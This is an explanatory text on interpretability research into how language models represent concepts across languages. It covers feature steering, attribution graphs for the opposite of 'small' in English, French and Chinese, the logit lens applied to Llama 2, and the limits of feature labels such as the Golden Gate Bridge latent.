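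To see what the bridge latent does, Templeton and colleagues fixed its activation at ten times the highest value they had observed. The model then began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction pushes the output towards the bridge. But because the model never reaches that activation by itself, the experiment doesn't show what the latent contributes at ordinary strength.

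In one experiment, researchers gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off each active latent in turn. The five that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked for his team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered most, but the ones for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The model seems to use the idea of California, which the prompt never mentions, only when the question needs it. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no such intermediate ideas.

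### "Small" in three languages

A model might still use a latent differently in each language even if the latent responds to the same idea in several. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this with attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

The three graphs had a similar structure. In all three languages, one group of latents represented smallness, another represented the request for an opposite, and a third represented largeness. Other latents represented the language of the prompt, based on clues such as the opening quotation mark, and helped determine whether the output was "large", "grand" or "大". Of the 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of them appeared in all three graphs after pruning, so a latent could be active in every language without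 being equally important in each.

The researchers then swapped each part separately:

1. They suppressed the latents for opposites and added latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
2. They replaced the latents for smallness with latents for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
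3. They replaced the latents that track the language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

These are good tests, because latents found in English had the expected effects in French and Chinese. But the first swap needed an unnatural strength, six times the activation the synonym latents had on the original English prompt. The effect began at about four times that activation in every language. The step from smallness to largeness also seemed to depend on which positions the attention heads attended to, which the graphs can't represent. And in each swap the researchers changed a group of latents, so the experiment doesn't show that there is a single unit for "opposite".

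Lindsey and colleagues also measured more broadly how much languages share latents, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of latents active on both versions of a paragraph by the number active on either. If 300 latents are active on the English version, 300 on the Chinese one and 150 on both, the overlap is 150/450, or a third. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

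The overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. This suggests that more capable models share more between languages. But the comparison involves only two models, and some of the difference could come from their separate dictionaries.

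The general picture doesn't depend on dictionaries. Arora and colleagues repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using ordinary neurons, and found hundreds that strongly encode the language and tens that encode the word's meaning or the requested relation. The language neurons were spread through the model, with most in the last layers. The meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the relation neurons were only in the middle. An idea such as "opposite" seems to be encoded in a recognisable part of the model, but by many neurons rather than one.

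### Does the shared part lean towards English?

Language models usually learn from far more English than any other language, so what looks like a space shared across languages could really be English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for signs of this in Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which applies the final matrix that normally produces the next-token scores to the residual stream at a middle layer. This roughly shows what the model would output if it stopped there.

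In one example, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent, "flower", had noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle layers. The Chinese word overtook it only later, then rose steeply over the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

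Wendler and colleagues thought it was too simple to conclude from this that the model translates into English and then out again. The logit lens can only output tokens, so if a vector represents the idea of a flower in no particular language, the lens will still show whichever word is closest. Suppose such a vector scores 3 for "flower" and 2 for the Chinese word. If those are the only candidates, the lens gives "flower" a probability of 73%. If the vector becomes three times as long, the scores are 9 and 6, and the probability is 95%. A vector that leans only slightly towards English can therefore give the English word a high probability.

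The researchers also concluded from the geometry of the vectors that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space", partly separate from the space of words, that lies closer to English than to other languages. Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar view of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They thought its shared latents were genuinely multilingual, but found that the latents for largeness often had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depended more on language-specific latents. They described English as the default output.

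Both sides of the debate over whether models "think in English" accept that languages share representations in the middle layers and that English has an advantage. The remaining question is whether the sharing depends on English, and the best way to test that is to change the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models retrained with different proportions of English. The models formed shared representations and used similar circuits for equivalent questions in different languages. The last layers translated from an internal pivot language into the language of the answer, and altering a small set of latents there could change the output language. The mixture of languages in the training data also shaped the shared representations. English's advantage may therefore come from its large share of the training data, but these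 results don't show that a model trained without English would share as much across languages.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process that occurs in both English and Chinese. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) examines why models sometimes switch language mid-answer. It identifies small groups of neurons that help maintain the intended language and describes a second process that represents the meaning.

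Sharing between languages isn't complete, though. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from the fact that a model can answer a multi-step question in English and fail on the same question in another language. This would be surprising if every step used the same units in both languages. The model may lack a required fact in the second language, or it may have the fact but be unable to retrieve it when asked in that language.

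### What does a label claim?

Calling a latent "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" suggests that it is active whenever the bridge comes up, that it is active only then, and that the model uses it to process information about the bridge. Each of these claims needs a separate test, and the latent has passed only some of the tests.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is specific to the bridge when it is strongly active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activations fitted the feature's label, and the strongest all fitted. Weaker activations fitted less well, and some were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges or monuments. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader worried that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time this one is active, the text has nothing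 to do with the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues had already addressed this kind of concern. They expected very weak activations not to mean much, and pointed out that the largest ones have the most effect on the model. That is a reasonable defence of the label as a description of what the latent mainly does, but it is less convincing for circuits. One commenter on the post imagined a later unit that adds the bridge latent to a latent for positive sentiment. We would know what the later unit means when the bridge latent is strongly active, but not when both inputs are weak, because nobody has interpreted the weak activations.

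It is harder to measure whether a latent responds every time its concept appears. The results on the Wikipedia sentences are encouraging, but each sentence names the bridge. The brain sciences latent missed most of the relevant passages. Templeton and colleagues also noted that a latent may represent something narrower than its label, so it might not activate on every passage that fits the label.

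For most of these units, a more accurate label would be something like "strong references to the Golden Gate Bridge". This is less exciting than "the concept of the bridge", but still surprising, because a unit that merely recognised the English words wouldn't respond to a photograph or a sentence in Greek.

### Shared within a model, or between models?

A latent that works in three languages is not evidence for universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features. All three languages are in one network, which saves space by using one set of units for all of them. Another network could share units across languages just as much and still divide up concepts differently.

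Goh and colleagues examined four CLIP models, and Donald Trump was the only person they found a neuron for in all four. Each model had a neuron for Australia, but some seemed to lack one for the United Kingdom and to include it in a neuron for Europe instead. The researchers guessed that a place is more likely to get its own neuron if it doesn't fit naturally into a larger group.
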